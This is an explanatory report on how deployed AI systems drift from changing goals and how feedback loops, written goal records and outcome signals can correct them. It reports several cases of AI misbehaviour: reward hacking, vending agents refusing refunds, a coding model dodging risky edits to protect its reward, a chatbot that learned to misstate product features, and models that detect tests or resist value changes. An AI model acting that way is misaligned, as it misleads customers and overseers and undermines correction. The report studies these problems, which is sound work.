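# Keeping deployed AI systems aligned with changing goals through feedback from real-world outcomes

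## How deployed systems drift from their goals, and what a feedback loop does

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, engineers take a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and run it on messages that people have already sorted. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model's answers mostly match theirs. Systems that recommend films, score loan applications or chat with customers are built in broadly the same way, as are AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Developers deploy a system when they put it to work on real cases. From then on, the examples used to build it grow older, while its users, its surroundings and sometimes its purpose change.

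A system is aligned when it does what the people entitled to set its goals want. Alignment drift is a gap that grows after deployment between what a system does and what its legitimate goals now require. The gap can grow even if nobody changes the system. Developers try to close it with a feedback loop, in which the results of a system's actions change how it acts later.

### Training fixes a stand-in for the goal

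Training needs a number to push up or down, and goals rarely come as numbers. Developers therefore pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of the real goal. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, pass through several proxies in turn. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating such models, describe three stages. In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). It does so by minimising

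$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where T is the length of the text and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The better the guesses, the lower the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same kind of loss to pairs of requests and good replies. In the last stage people compare replies, and developers often use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. They then adjust the language model to raise that predicted rating, while limiting how far each update can move it.

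The model has learned to produce likely text, then text that resembles approved answers, then text that a second model predicts people will like. These goals overlap with being useful but aren't the same as it. The training text also stops at some month, and the raters judged by what they valued at the time. Chen and colleagues note that repeating pre-training on fresh data costs too much to do often, so a deployed model usually relies on outdated information about the world.

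A hypothetical online crockery shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message, any photo and the order history, then pays the refund, refuses it, asks for more evidence or passes the case to an employee. The shop commissioned it during a backlog, when customers were waiting nine days for a reply, so the developers trained and judged it only on the time from complaint to closed case. A year later the backlog has gone, and the owner cares more about keeping customers and limiting fraud. Closing times are still excellent, but they don't show whether the model meets these new goals, because a case closes even when the model pays a fraudulent claim or sends a refusal so curt that an honest customer gives up.

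Economists and engineers call this problem Goodhart's law. A statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. Before the shop rewarded speed, quick cases were probably the ones that had gone well, with a clear photo and an obvious answer. Training on speed favours whatever closes cases quickly, so speed becomes a weaker sign that a case went well. Reward hacking is a more extreme form of the problem, in which a system scores well on its reward or metric without doing what the metric was meant to measure.

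In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents at running businesses, had each model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with 500 dollars, and told it to make as much money as it could. Claude Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. This was reward hacking if the money was meant as a measure of running a decent shop, but if the instruction meant exactly what it said, the models followed it. A high score didn't require misconduct, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most, at 15,515 dollars against 9,235 for Opus 5.5, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

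### Four sources of drift

The world can change while the owner's goals stay the same, and statisticians distinguish two forms of this. In data drift, the inputs change. For example, the shop starts selling glassware and receives photos of broken glass instead of chipped plates. In concept drift, the correct answer changes for the same input. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, data drift is a change in P(x) and concept drift is a change in P(y | x).

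Refund fraud in China shows how a system's inputs and the right response to them can change at the same time. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the newspaper *Workers' Daily*, described buyers who use AI to make pictures of damaged goods and claim refunds without returning anything. A court in Hunan province convicted a man who had faked photos of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, collected refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the undamaged fruit. Fabricated photos are a new kind of input, and they also make honest photos less reliable as evidence. A picture of a cracked plate that once justified an immediate refund is now weaker grounds for one. 肖 gives cases but no overall rate of fraud, so a shop cannot use the article to decide how much less to trust customers' photos.

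The legitimate goal can also change even when the world does not. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, spent a year or more promoting a customer-service chatbot that it said did the work of 700 people. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, then conceded that the company had given cost too much weight in judging the arrangement and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The change was modest, with two new freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson still called the company "AI-first". The goal itself may not have changed, since Klarna presumably wanted good service all along and perhaps only discovered that its measure of success had left quality out. Either way, the chatbot faces concept drift that began with the people in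 charge, because answers that had counted as successes no longer do.

Sometimes the system itself changes the people or data around it. A music service puts a song at the top of a list, listeners click on it partly because it is at the top, and the service treats the clicks as evidence that the song belongs there. Researchers call it a performative effect when a deployed model influences the data and outcomes that its developers later use to train or judge it. If the refund assistant pays every claim under 20 euros that comes with a photo, some buyers will notice, and small claims with photos will multiply. A system may even change what its users want, which makes their later approval hard to interpret.

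This kind of drift can happen without retraining, because a model's surroundings include its own earlier output. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that work together over long periods, argues that behaviour can deteriorate while the model's weights stay fixed. The agents write to a shared memory and read from it at the next step, so small departures compound. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes something similar between one person and a chatbot. Over a long series of conversations, the replies depend more on the shared history and less on the current message. The paper offers a conceptual framework and uses "alignment drift" only for this process, which is much narrower than the use in this report. It also notes that users may feel better served while the replies get worse, which matters for any scheme built on ratings.

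Finally, developers' updates can change a system's behavior in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how ChatGPT came to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a training reward meant to encourage that personality had scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than otherwise comparable answers.

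The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit of mentioning goblins grew at nearly the same relative pace without them. According to OpenAI, this could have happened because training rewarded a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happened to mention the creatures. The model would then have mentioned them more often, and later fine-tuning on some of its answers would have made the next model even more likely to do so. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. Goblins do little harm, but a tendency to flatter customers or approve their claims could presumably spread the same way and would be harder to spot.

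Different sources of drift need different fixes. Retraining on last month's cases helps when the inputs have changed. It doesn't help with a changed goal if those cases are still labeled according to the old one, and it can make the drift worse when the system has influenced its own data.

### Once round the loop

One feedback loop increased the number of goblins, and OpenAI used another to reduce it. A loop can amplify a deviation (positive feedback) or shrink it (negative feedback). A developer who wants to keep a system aligned is trying to build a negative feedback loop, which has six stages that the refund assistant can illustrate.

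The assistant acts by refunding 30 euros to a buyer who complained of a cracked bowl forty seconds earlier. The shop then has to observe what followed. The outcome is what happens in the world, whether or not anyone reports it. Here it includes whether the bowl was really cracked and whether the buyer orders again in the spring. The shop sees very little of this. It has only feedback signals, which are the recorded traces of outcomes and reactions, such as a five-star rating or the absence of a second complaint.

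Somebody then has to interpret those traces. A buyer who never writes again may be content, may have given up, or may have got a free bowl by cheating. Feedback distortion is any process that makes signals inaccurate measures of outcomes. For example, a clothing seller told 肖 that refusing a refund can bring bad reviews and complaints, which lower a shop's rating and its visibility on the platform. A shop that tuned its assistant on ratings would therefore penalise it for refusing fraudulent refund claims.

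Next, the shop decides whether to update the assistant, leave it alone or give it less to do. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom 肖 interviewed, proposes that automated systems screen small, ordinary claims while people review frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders. An update can range from adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions to retraining the model. Last, the shop checks whether the new version brings the intended improvement and whether it causes problems elsewhere, such as turning away honest customers. If the problems are serious, the shop restores the old version, a step called rollback. Otherwise it deploys the new version, and the loop begins again with that version's first refund.

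### Steering compared with planning everything in advance

The alternative to feedback is to specify the right behaviour so completely that it never needs correcting. Few people count on this, and control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, explains why. A driverless car with its cameras covered could in principle cross a city on a precomputed list of steering movements, but the list would have to anticipate every gust, every patch of wet road and every other driver, and small errors would accumulate. A car with working cameras needs only a rough route because it can correct its steering along the way. Proofs for many motion tasks show that a controller with sensors can guarantee a safe arrival despite any disturbance up to a given size, whereas there is typically some disturbance that makes a plan fixed in advance fail.

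Designers of AI systems cannot predict everything people will want in new circumstances. For example, they cannot list in advance how an assistant should treat every kind of claim customers will make, including claims that depend on technology not yet invented. Any proposal for keeping a system aligned over a long period therefore needs a way to take in new information about what people want.

A toy calculation shows what correction buys, and what it depends on. Let g be the assistant's excess leniency: the percentage of claims it pays minus the percentage the owner would pay if she knew all the facts. Suppose that fraudsters improve, adding d = 1 point a week, and that staff remove a fraction k of the gap they measure, m. Then

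$$g_{n+1} = g_n + d - k\,m_n$$

Without correction, the gap grows by 1 point a week (d) and reaches 52 points in a year. If staff measure it accurately and remove half of it every week (k = 0.5), it settles at d/k, or 2 points, even if nobody predicts any of the fraudsters' tactics.

A feedback loop that works perfectly can still steer a system to the wrong place if its measurements are biased. Suppose the shop's figures understate leniency by 10 points because nobody complains about a refund they did not deserve. The assistant looks too strict at first, so staff loosen it, and the true gap grows until it settles at 12 points, when the measured gap is only 2. If the figures are instead accurate but four weeks old, removing half the measured gap each week makes the assistant swing between too lenient and too strict, by more each time. Staff can avoid this only by removing less than about 35%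 of the measured gap each week, which leaves a larger gap once the assistant settles.

A controller therefore needs a reliable sensor, a known target and a short delay. Deployed AI systems often lack all of these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is the fullest survey of the problem and draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The sensors are poor; workshop participants, for example, expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Developers could score a system's decisions against verified correct answers, but these are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant remarked that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". These practitioners' reports show that the difficulties are familiar, but not how often each one causes monitoring to fail.

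The delay in getting feedback varies widely with the task. A navigation app learns how long a trip took as soon as it ends, while a bank may wait one to three months for a cardholder to dispute a fraudulent payment. A shop owner who wants to know whether customers stay could easily wait a year.

The comparison with a car is weakest when it comes to the target. A car's passengers know where they are going, but people who use or own an AI system are often still working out what they want from it, and the system can influence what they decide. Unlike a thermostat, a capable agent could also have a reason to prevent changes to its target. If it single-mindedly pursued its current estimate of people's wishes, it could do better by that estimate if it stopped anyone from revising that estimate.

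Testing before release cannot make up for poor monitoring afterward. Rao and colleagues point out that most such tests are run in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do, and that a model can respond differently to the same input at different times. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently once the test is over.

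## Stating the goal and deciding who may change it

A feedback loop needs a goal that somebody has written down separately, because the feedback may not show when the goal changes. When the owner of the crockery shop began to care more about keeping customers and limiting fraud than about speed, nothing in the shop's data changed. Claims arrived and closed as before, and customers gave much the same ratings. Developers who had only those signals would have kept improving speed.

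The signals can also change when the goal has not. Suppose ratings fall for claims that staff hold for two days to check for fraud. The checks may have become slower, the low ratings may come from cheats, or customers may have got used to instant refunds. The owner might respond differently in each case, but none of them means she has stopped caring about fraud. If the shop had defined its goal as high ratings, it would have no reason to keep the checks.

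### Why people's answers change

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions, shuffling the details so that participants wouldn't recognise them. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and they were least consistent when a case involved many trade-offs.

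Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The recorded choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well. The sessions spanned two weeks at most, too short to show how moral views shift over years.

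AI systems also make the opposite mistake of missing real changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user mentions becoming a chief executive but doesn't say that she now prefers direct advice to Socratic discussion. The researchers asked 25 models to pick the reply that suited the user's current preferences from five options. The best model got 52.8% right, and when a preference had changed, the models' wrong answers tended to fit the outdated preference. The questions were hard by design, since the researchers kept only those that five models had failed without the conversation history. Even so, adding a single sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models. That is a fairly direct argument for writing goal changes down instead of leaving a model to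 infer them, although a shop's change of policy isn't quite the same as a user's change of taste.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Only 17.5% of their planned life events came with large shifts in several related preferences, so a system that assumed such a shift after every new job or house move would usually be wrong too.

### When the system changes the person

A harder problem arises when the system helps to change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should obey. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction,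 it might have soothed her worries about her health because that worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content and approve of how she got there, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

The usual mathematical model of such a system leaves no room for this. In a Markov decision process, a system in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the system collects a reward R(s, a, s′). Training looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. The reward function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

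$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

S is the set of states of the world and A the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition function becomes

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

so an action at time t can alter the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which means that the same event can be good by the standards of one version of a person and bad by those of another.

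Let V_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π would earn on average over H steps if version θ of the person judged all of them. If some policy comes out best for every version, there is nothing to argue about. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy π satisfies

$$V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi')\quad\text{for every rival policy }\pi'\text{ and every version }\theta$$

Someone then has to decide whose judgement counts.

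Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob. At each step, a system can do nothing or show him conspiracy theories, which make him a believer until the next time it does nothing. Bob starts as a sceptic, who gives 10 points to inaction and −100 to the conspiracy content. As a believer, he gives the content 100 and inaction −100. Suppose that developers score each step by how Bob feels at the time. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him the content at every step costs 100 once and then earns 100 a step:

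$$-100+100(H-1)=100H-200$$

Over two steps, conversion earns 0 points and inaction earns 20. Over three steps, conversion earns 100 and inaction 30, and over ten steps, conversion earns 800 and inaction 100. A system that counts three or more steps therefore scores highest by converting him, even though he objected at the outset. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always makes the influence optimal if the person's long-run average reward after it exceeds the best average available without it. Their proof covers cases with two cognitive states and an influence that nobody can undo.

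Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the system's incentive to convert him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he is already a believer when the developers record his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy content forever. If he drifts back to scepticism by chance, that policy converts him again, because his new preferences don't count towards the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not solve this, because if the system has kept him a believer, he may ask for more conspiracy content.

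A defender of moment-by-moment scoring could reply that Bob is better off converted if the numbers are right. This reply assumes that a point of the sceptic's displeasure can be compared with a point of the believer's delight, which philosophers dispute. Letting the sceptic object more strongly as the horizon grows doesn't help either, because the believer could raise his own numbers in response.

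### Shorter horizons and other objectives

Bob the sceptic is safe from a system that counts only one or two steps, so developers might shorten the horizon. A shorter horizon prevents some kinds of influence. A system can't learn a ten-step plan for making someone dependent on it if training never runs past five steps, and it has less time to make up for displeasing people at first.

A one-step system, which optimizes only for the immediate response, also misses harm that arrives late. It will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses users' trust later, where a system with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make its users addicted, and even a one-step system would keep recommending conspiracy theories to a user who already believed them.

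Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each action | What the best policy does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converts him, from three steps up | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
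| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves a sceptic alone; keeps a believer converted | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
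| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, one step at a time | Leaves a sceptic alone; keeps a believer converted | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Somebody must pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. It then discards any policy for which another acceptable policy is better for some version and worse for none. It therefore permits influence that all versions welcome.

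Several of these objectives roughly resemble current practice. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Chatbot training, in which people rate a reply after reading it, is closer to final reward, which may be one reason chatbots flatter users.

None of the eight formulas works well in every case, and there may be no formula that does. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She gives the nudge −100 points when tired and 100 when energised, and all the numbers in her case match those in Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. A designer could add facts to the model until the cases differed, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant facts in practice.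 Somebody still has to judge which version of a person has the better claim to decide.

Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. When a friend's wishes change, people usually find acceptable ways to help without a theory of which self to serve. Societies also combine citizens' preferences despite proofs that no method of doing so has every desirable property. This suggests looking for a fair way to make the judgement and a way to notice when it was wrong, instead of waiting for the right formula.

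### Evidence and replies since 2024

The example of Bob and Diana is invented, but ordinary chatbots do shift what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

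The random assignment makes it hard to attribute the experimental result to participants' existing liking for chatbots, but it doesn't show that the change was bad. Some participants may simply have learned that the AI was more helpful than they expected. A preference induced by a system can still be legitimate, so its origin is a reason to examine it rather than dismiss it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and that AI systems influence people whatever their designers intend. They would instead give a system an influence budget, B:

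$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

Here d is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline π₀. A second limit caps the distance at any one step. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran also want the person to endorse the whole course of events in retrospect. That requirement alone would allow Bob's conversion, because Bob is delighted with it once he believes, so preventing such changes depends mainly on the budget. They leave open how to measure d, how large B should be and which baseline to use. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline for people whose existing course includes addiction.

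Too little change is a danger as well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose assistant keeps a running estimate of the user's values and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile, the values that would best suit the user's circumstances drift by v per step. If α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which it updates its estimate, and w the speed at which the user learns from experience, the user ends up behind by

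$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With the default settings of their simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user trails by 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 if the assistant exerted no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24. At the default settings, the assistant's estimate trails by 50 steps, only 10 behind the user, so the two seem to agree and the user keeps relying on the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The model assumes that some set of values is best for the circumstances, and the figures come from chosen settings, not from measurements of people. Still, a system could closely match its user's stated preferences in this way while keeping both itself and the user behind changing circumstances.

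Fast updating also has a drawback, because a system that follows every change in people's answers will follow changes caused by tiredness or by the system's own influence on them. A reasonable compromise is to let feedback adjust details quickly, but to change the goal itself only when someone with authority decides to.

### A goal record for the refund assistant

Software engineers number each version of a program and note who changed it and why. The shop could treat its goal the same way:

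| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers quickly until the backlog clears | Keep honest customers and limit fraud |
| If aims conflict | Put speed first | Up to 50 euros, risk a wrong payment; above that, ask an employee |
| Reason | Customers were waiting nine days | The backlog has gone |
| Authorised by | Owner | Owner, after consulting service staff |
| Fixed limits | None written | Pay every refund the law requires; never mislead a customer; always offer a route to an employee |
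| Next review | When the wait falls below two days | In six months |

If the shop had written down version 1 with its review date, the owner would have faced the question as soon as the backlog cleared instead of a year later. The stated reason should also show whether the goal is new or the old measure was bad. Klarna could have retreated from its chatbot for either reason. If the measure was bad, other systems that rely on it need checking too.

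Developers should attach the version number to every case they label. A claim that counted as a success under version 1 because it closed within a minute may be a failure under version 2. Without the number, nobody can tell from the training data which standard applied.

The record also needs rules about who may change what. Customers' reactions might be enough to change the assistant's wording or the order in which it asks for evidence. Service managers could change the 50-euro threshold, but only the owner could change the purpose. The assistant should not be able to edit the record, and it should ignore a customer's message claiming that the owner has approved a new policy. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives some reason to keep this authority outside the model. It found that larger language models were less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values, although it did not find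 that they actively resist such changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the related problem of constructing goals that accept updates.

Fixed limits are the parts of the goal that feedback may not change, however strong the feedback is. A written limit on refusing refunds would have settled whether the models in Andon Labs' vending simulation had misbehaved. Limits can be mistaken or go out of date, so the shop needs a way to revise them, but it should be slower than the process for changing the rest of the goal and might require approval from both the owner and a legal adviser. Making sure that a model stays within the limits after retraining is a separate technical problem.

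When feedback suggests that the goal should change, the shop can test the suggestion before acting on it. Suppose that after a year of instant refunds, customers complain about any two-day check. Staff could ask the same customers about the checks again a week later, to see whether their answer is stable, and ask for their reasons. They could then ask people whose preferences the assistant hasn't shaped, such as new customers or, better, a randomly chosen group whose claims employees have always handled. Staff should tell both groups what the checks are for and how much fraud costs. If the second group accepts a short wait on large claims and the first doesn't, the assistant probably caused some of the impatience, and the owner has good reason to keep the checks.

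The comparison gives her evidence but doesn't settle the question. People whom a system has never influenced may know less about it, like the participants who hadn't yet talked to an AI, and when Diana is tired, the absence of nudges doesn't improve her judgment. If the groups disagree, the owner has to decide which is better placed to judge, and record why. Alice's assistant could do something similar by asking her at the start what should happen if she later changes her mind. She might choose a day's delay, or a conversation with a friend who hasn't been listening to the assistant.

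The owner can be influenced too. If the assistant writes the weekly summary she reads, and the summary leads with closing times, she may start caring about closing times again. Before she authorises version 3, she would benefit from consulting someone who has seen the customers' letters but not the summaries.

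## Choosing which outcomes to measure

The shop now wants to keep honest customers and limit fraud, but it cannot yet tell on the day a claim closes whether it has done either. In the meantime it has to record something else, and everything it could record misses part of what the owner cares about.

A signal with a short delay lets staff correct the assistant before a mistake spreads, and one with wide coverage includes customers who would never fill in a survey. Cost limits how quickly and how widely the shop can measure. Two other properties get less attention: whether the person giving the signal has seen the result yet, and whether the assistant can change the signal without changing the outcome.

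| Signal | Delay | Coverage | Cost | Has its giver seen the result? | How the system can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Seconds | Very low | Very low | Usually not yet | Easily, by flattering people or promising too much |
| Behaviour, such as kept edits or repeat contacts | Minutes to weeks | High | Low | Often, at least in part | Fairly easily, by making the behaviour harder or avoiding difficult tasks |
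| Checked task results, such as a payment that arrived | Seconds to days | High where a clear answer exists, otherwise none | High to set up, then low | The check covers only what the records show | With difficulty, unless it can alter the records or the test |
| Expert audits | Days to weeks | A small sample | High | Experts see the case file but seldom what happened later | With difficulty, unless experts rely on its own account of the case |
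| Late outcomes, such as health or customer retention | Months to years | High if someone keeps records | Low to record, high to wait for | Yes, though they may not know the cause | With difficulty, although it can trap customers instead of satisfying them |

These are rough judgements, and small details of a system can overturn them. For example, an assistant that controls the only contact form can easily suppress repeat contacts, but not if customers can also get in touch by phone.

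### What people click and what they do

Ratings are direct, but very few people give them. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that 372 Google developers using a coding assistant over nine weeks clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. The few people who do give ratings may be unusually pleased, unusually angry or just polite.

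Behaviour is much more plentiful but harder to interpret. Someone may repeat a question because the answer was wrong or because they want another version. Hong and colleagues point out that people share replies both to praise them and to complain about them. The researchers also count a user as skimming if the next message comes within 30 seconds, with a lower limit for short replies, but a person who found the answer in the first line would also respond quickly.

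The wording of a user's next message says a little about how well an answer worked. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of developers' follow-ups, which gave a signal on about 8% of turns, mostly negative. The model's judgments matched human labels 75% of the time. Developers with a more positive average tone were slightly more likely to be using the assistant a month later (correlation 0.15). Tone also reflects what developers believe about an answer, so they can be annoyed by correct code or delighted with code that contains a subtle bug.

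An edit that the developer keeps is better evidence because they have had some chance to try the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, which typically arrive within an hour. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two versions, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Both measures are close to what Cursor trained the model to improve, so an outside check would be stronger evidence that the code got better.

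Composer also learned to influence the signal. Its reward depended partly on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A shop could make the same mistake by counting complaints only among the claims its assistant decides. Passing every awkward claim to an employee would then improve the assistant's record and worsen the employees'. Counting complaints per claim received, whoever handled it, avoids this.

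### Checked results and expert audits

A check compares the system's work with something other than a user's impression. For the refund assistant, software can confirm that the order exists, that it included the item and that the bank accepted the payment, but not that the bowl was cracked.

Records can be incomplete even where a clear answer exists. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues built a customer-support agent for a company's referral programme and checked 8,680 factual claims from human operators' earlier replies. About a quarter lacked full support in the documents and customer records available to the agent, often because operators had access to records the agent didn't. A simple check would have marked many true statements as unsupported. Stoianov and colleagues instead used the gaps to improve the documents and tools, and trained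 the agent only on claims it could verify.

They then tested the agent against the company's older, scripted bot in an A/B test with about 17,500 conversations on each side, and used three kinds of signal together:

| Signal | Older bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers' repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations in which experts found an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

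The share of closed conversations is available almost immediately but, like the shop's closing times, it can look good because customers gave up. The repeat-contact figures make that explanation less likely, and the expert reviews make it less likely still. The first row alone would have been much less convincing. But 48 hours is too short to catch a customer who waits a week for a payment before complaining.

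In an earlier trial, the audit revealed a difference in quality that was not apparent from the share of conversations each version closed by itself. A version trained to imitate a stronger model's answers closed 82.2%, close to the 84.4% closed by the version the company eventually chose. But experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's reviewed conversations and 0.9% of the second's. Similarity to the operators' answer templates was also a poor guide to performance. A third version followed the templates more closely and won 74.2% of the decided comparisons on that measure, yet it closed only 78.6% of conversations.

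AI judges can read every case, which makes them an attractive substitute for experts, but they can miss many failures. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly to a reply, using equal numbers of each. All 26 leaned towards predicting good reactions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones. A judge that Hong and colleagues trained on real user feedback recognised 72.4% of the bad ones. Such a judge can help find cases for a person to review, but an audit that misses more than a quarter of the failures can't establish that failures are rare.

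### Asking before or after the consequences

Most chatbots ask for a rating at the end of the conversation, when users can judge it only by what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has just shaped those expectations. A chatbot trained on these ratings can score well by making users optimistic, even if things turn out badly.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple remedy, showing people the consequences before asking for their opinion. In the main experiment, a buyer in a simulated shop needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three options whose features only the chatbot can see. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

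Liang and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model to talk to buyers, who were played by a larger language model. One copy was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the buyer had learned something about the outcome, such as whether a television really had 8K resolution. With immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the buyers' actual score fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the actual score was +0.18.

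The chatbot could influence what buyers expected, but it couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution. This is also why the outcomes can be simulated, as long as the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's claims. Even when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, the buyers' score was +0.12.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways:

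| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings for this kind of advice. It is weaker evidence for hindsight feedback in general, because the participants were assigned their requirements and could learn the relevant outcome in a moment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

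Their mathematics shows how much waiting can matter. Suppose that each period's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that each period counts γ times as much as the one before. If evaluators see the outcome up to N periods after the conversation, the difference they measure between two systems is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

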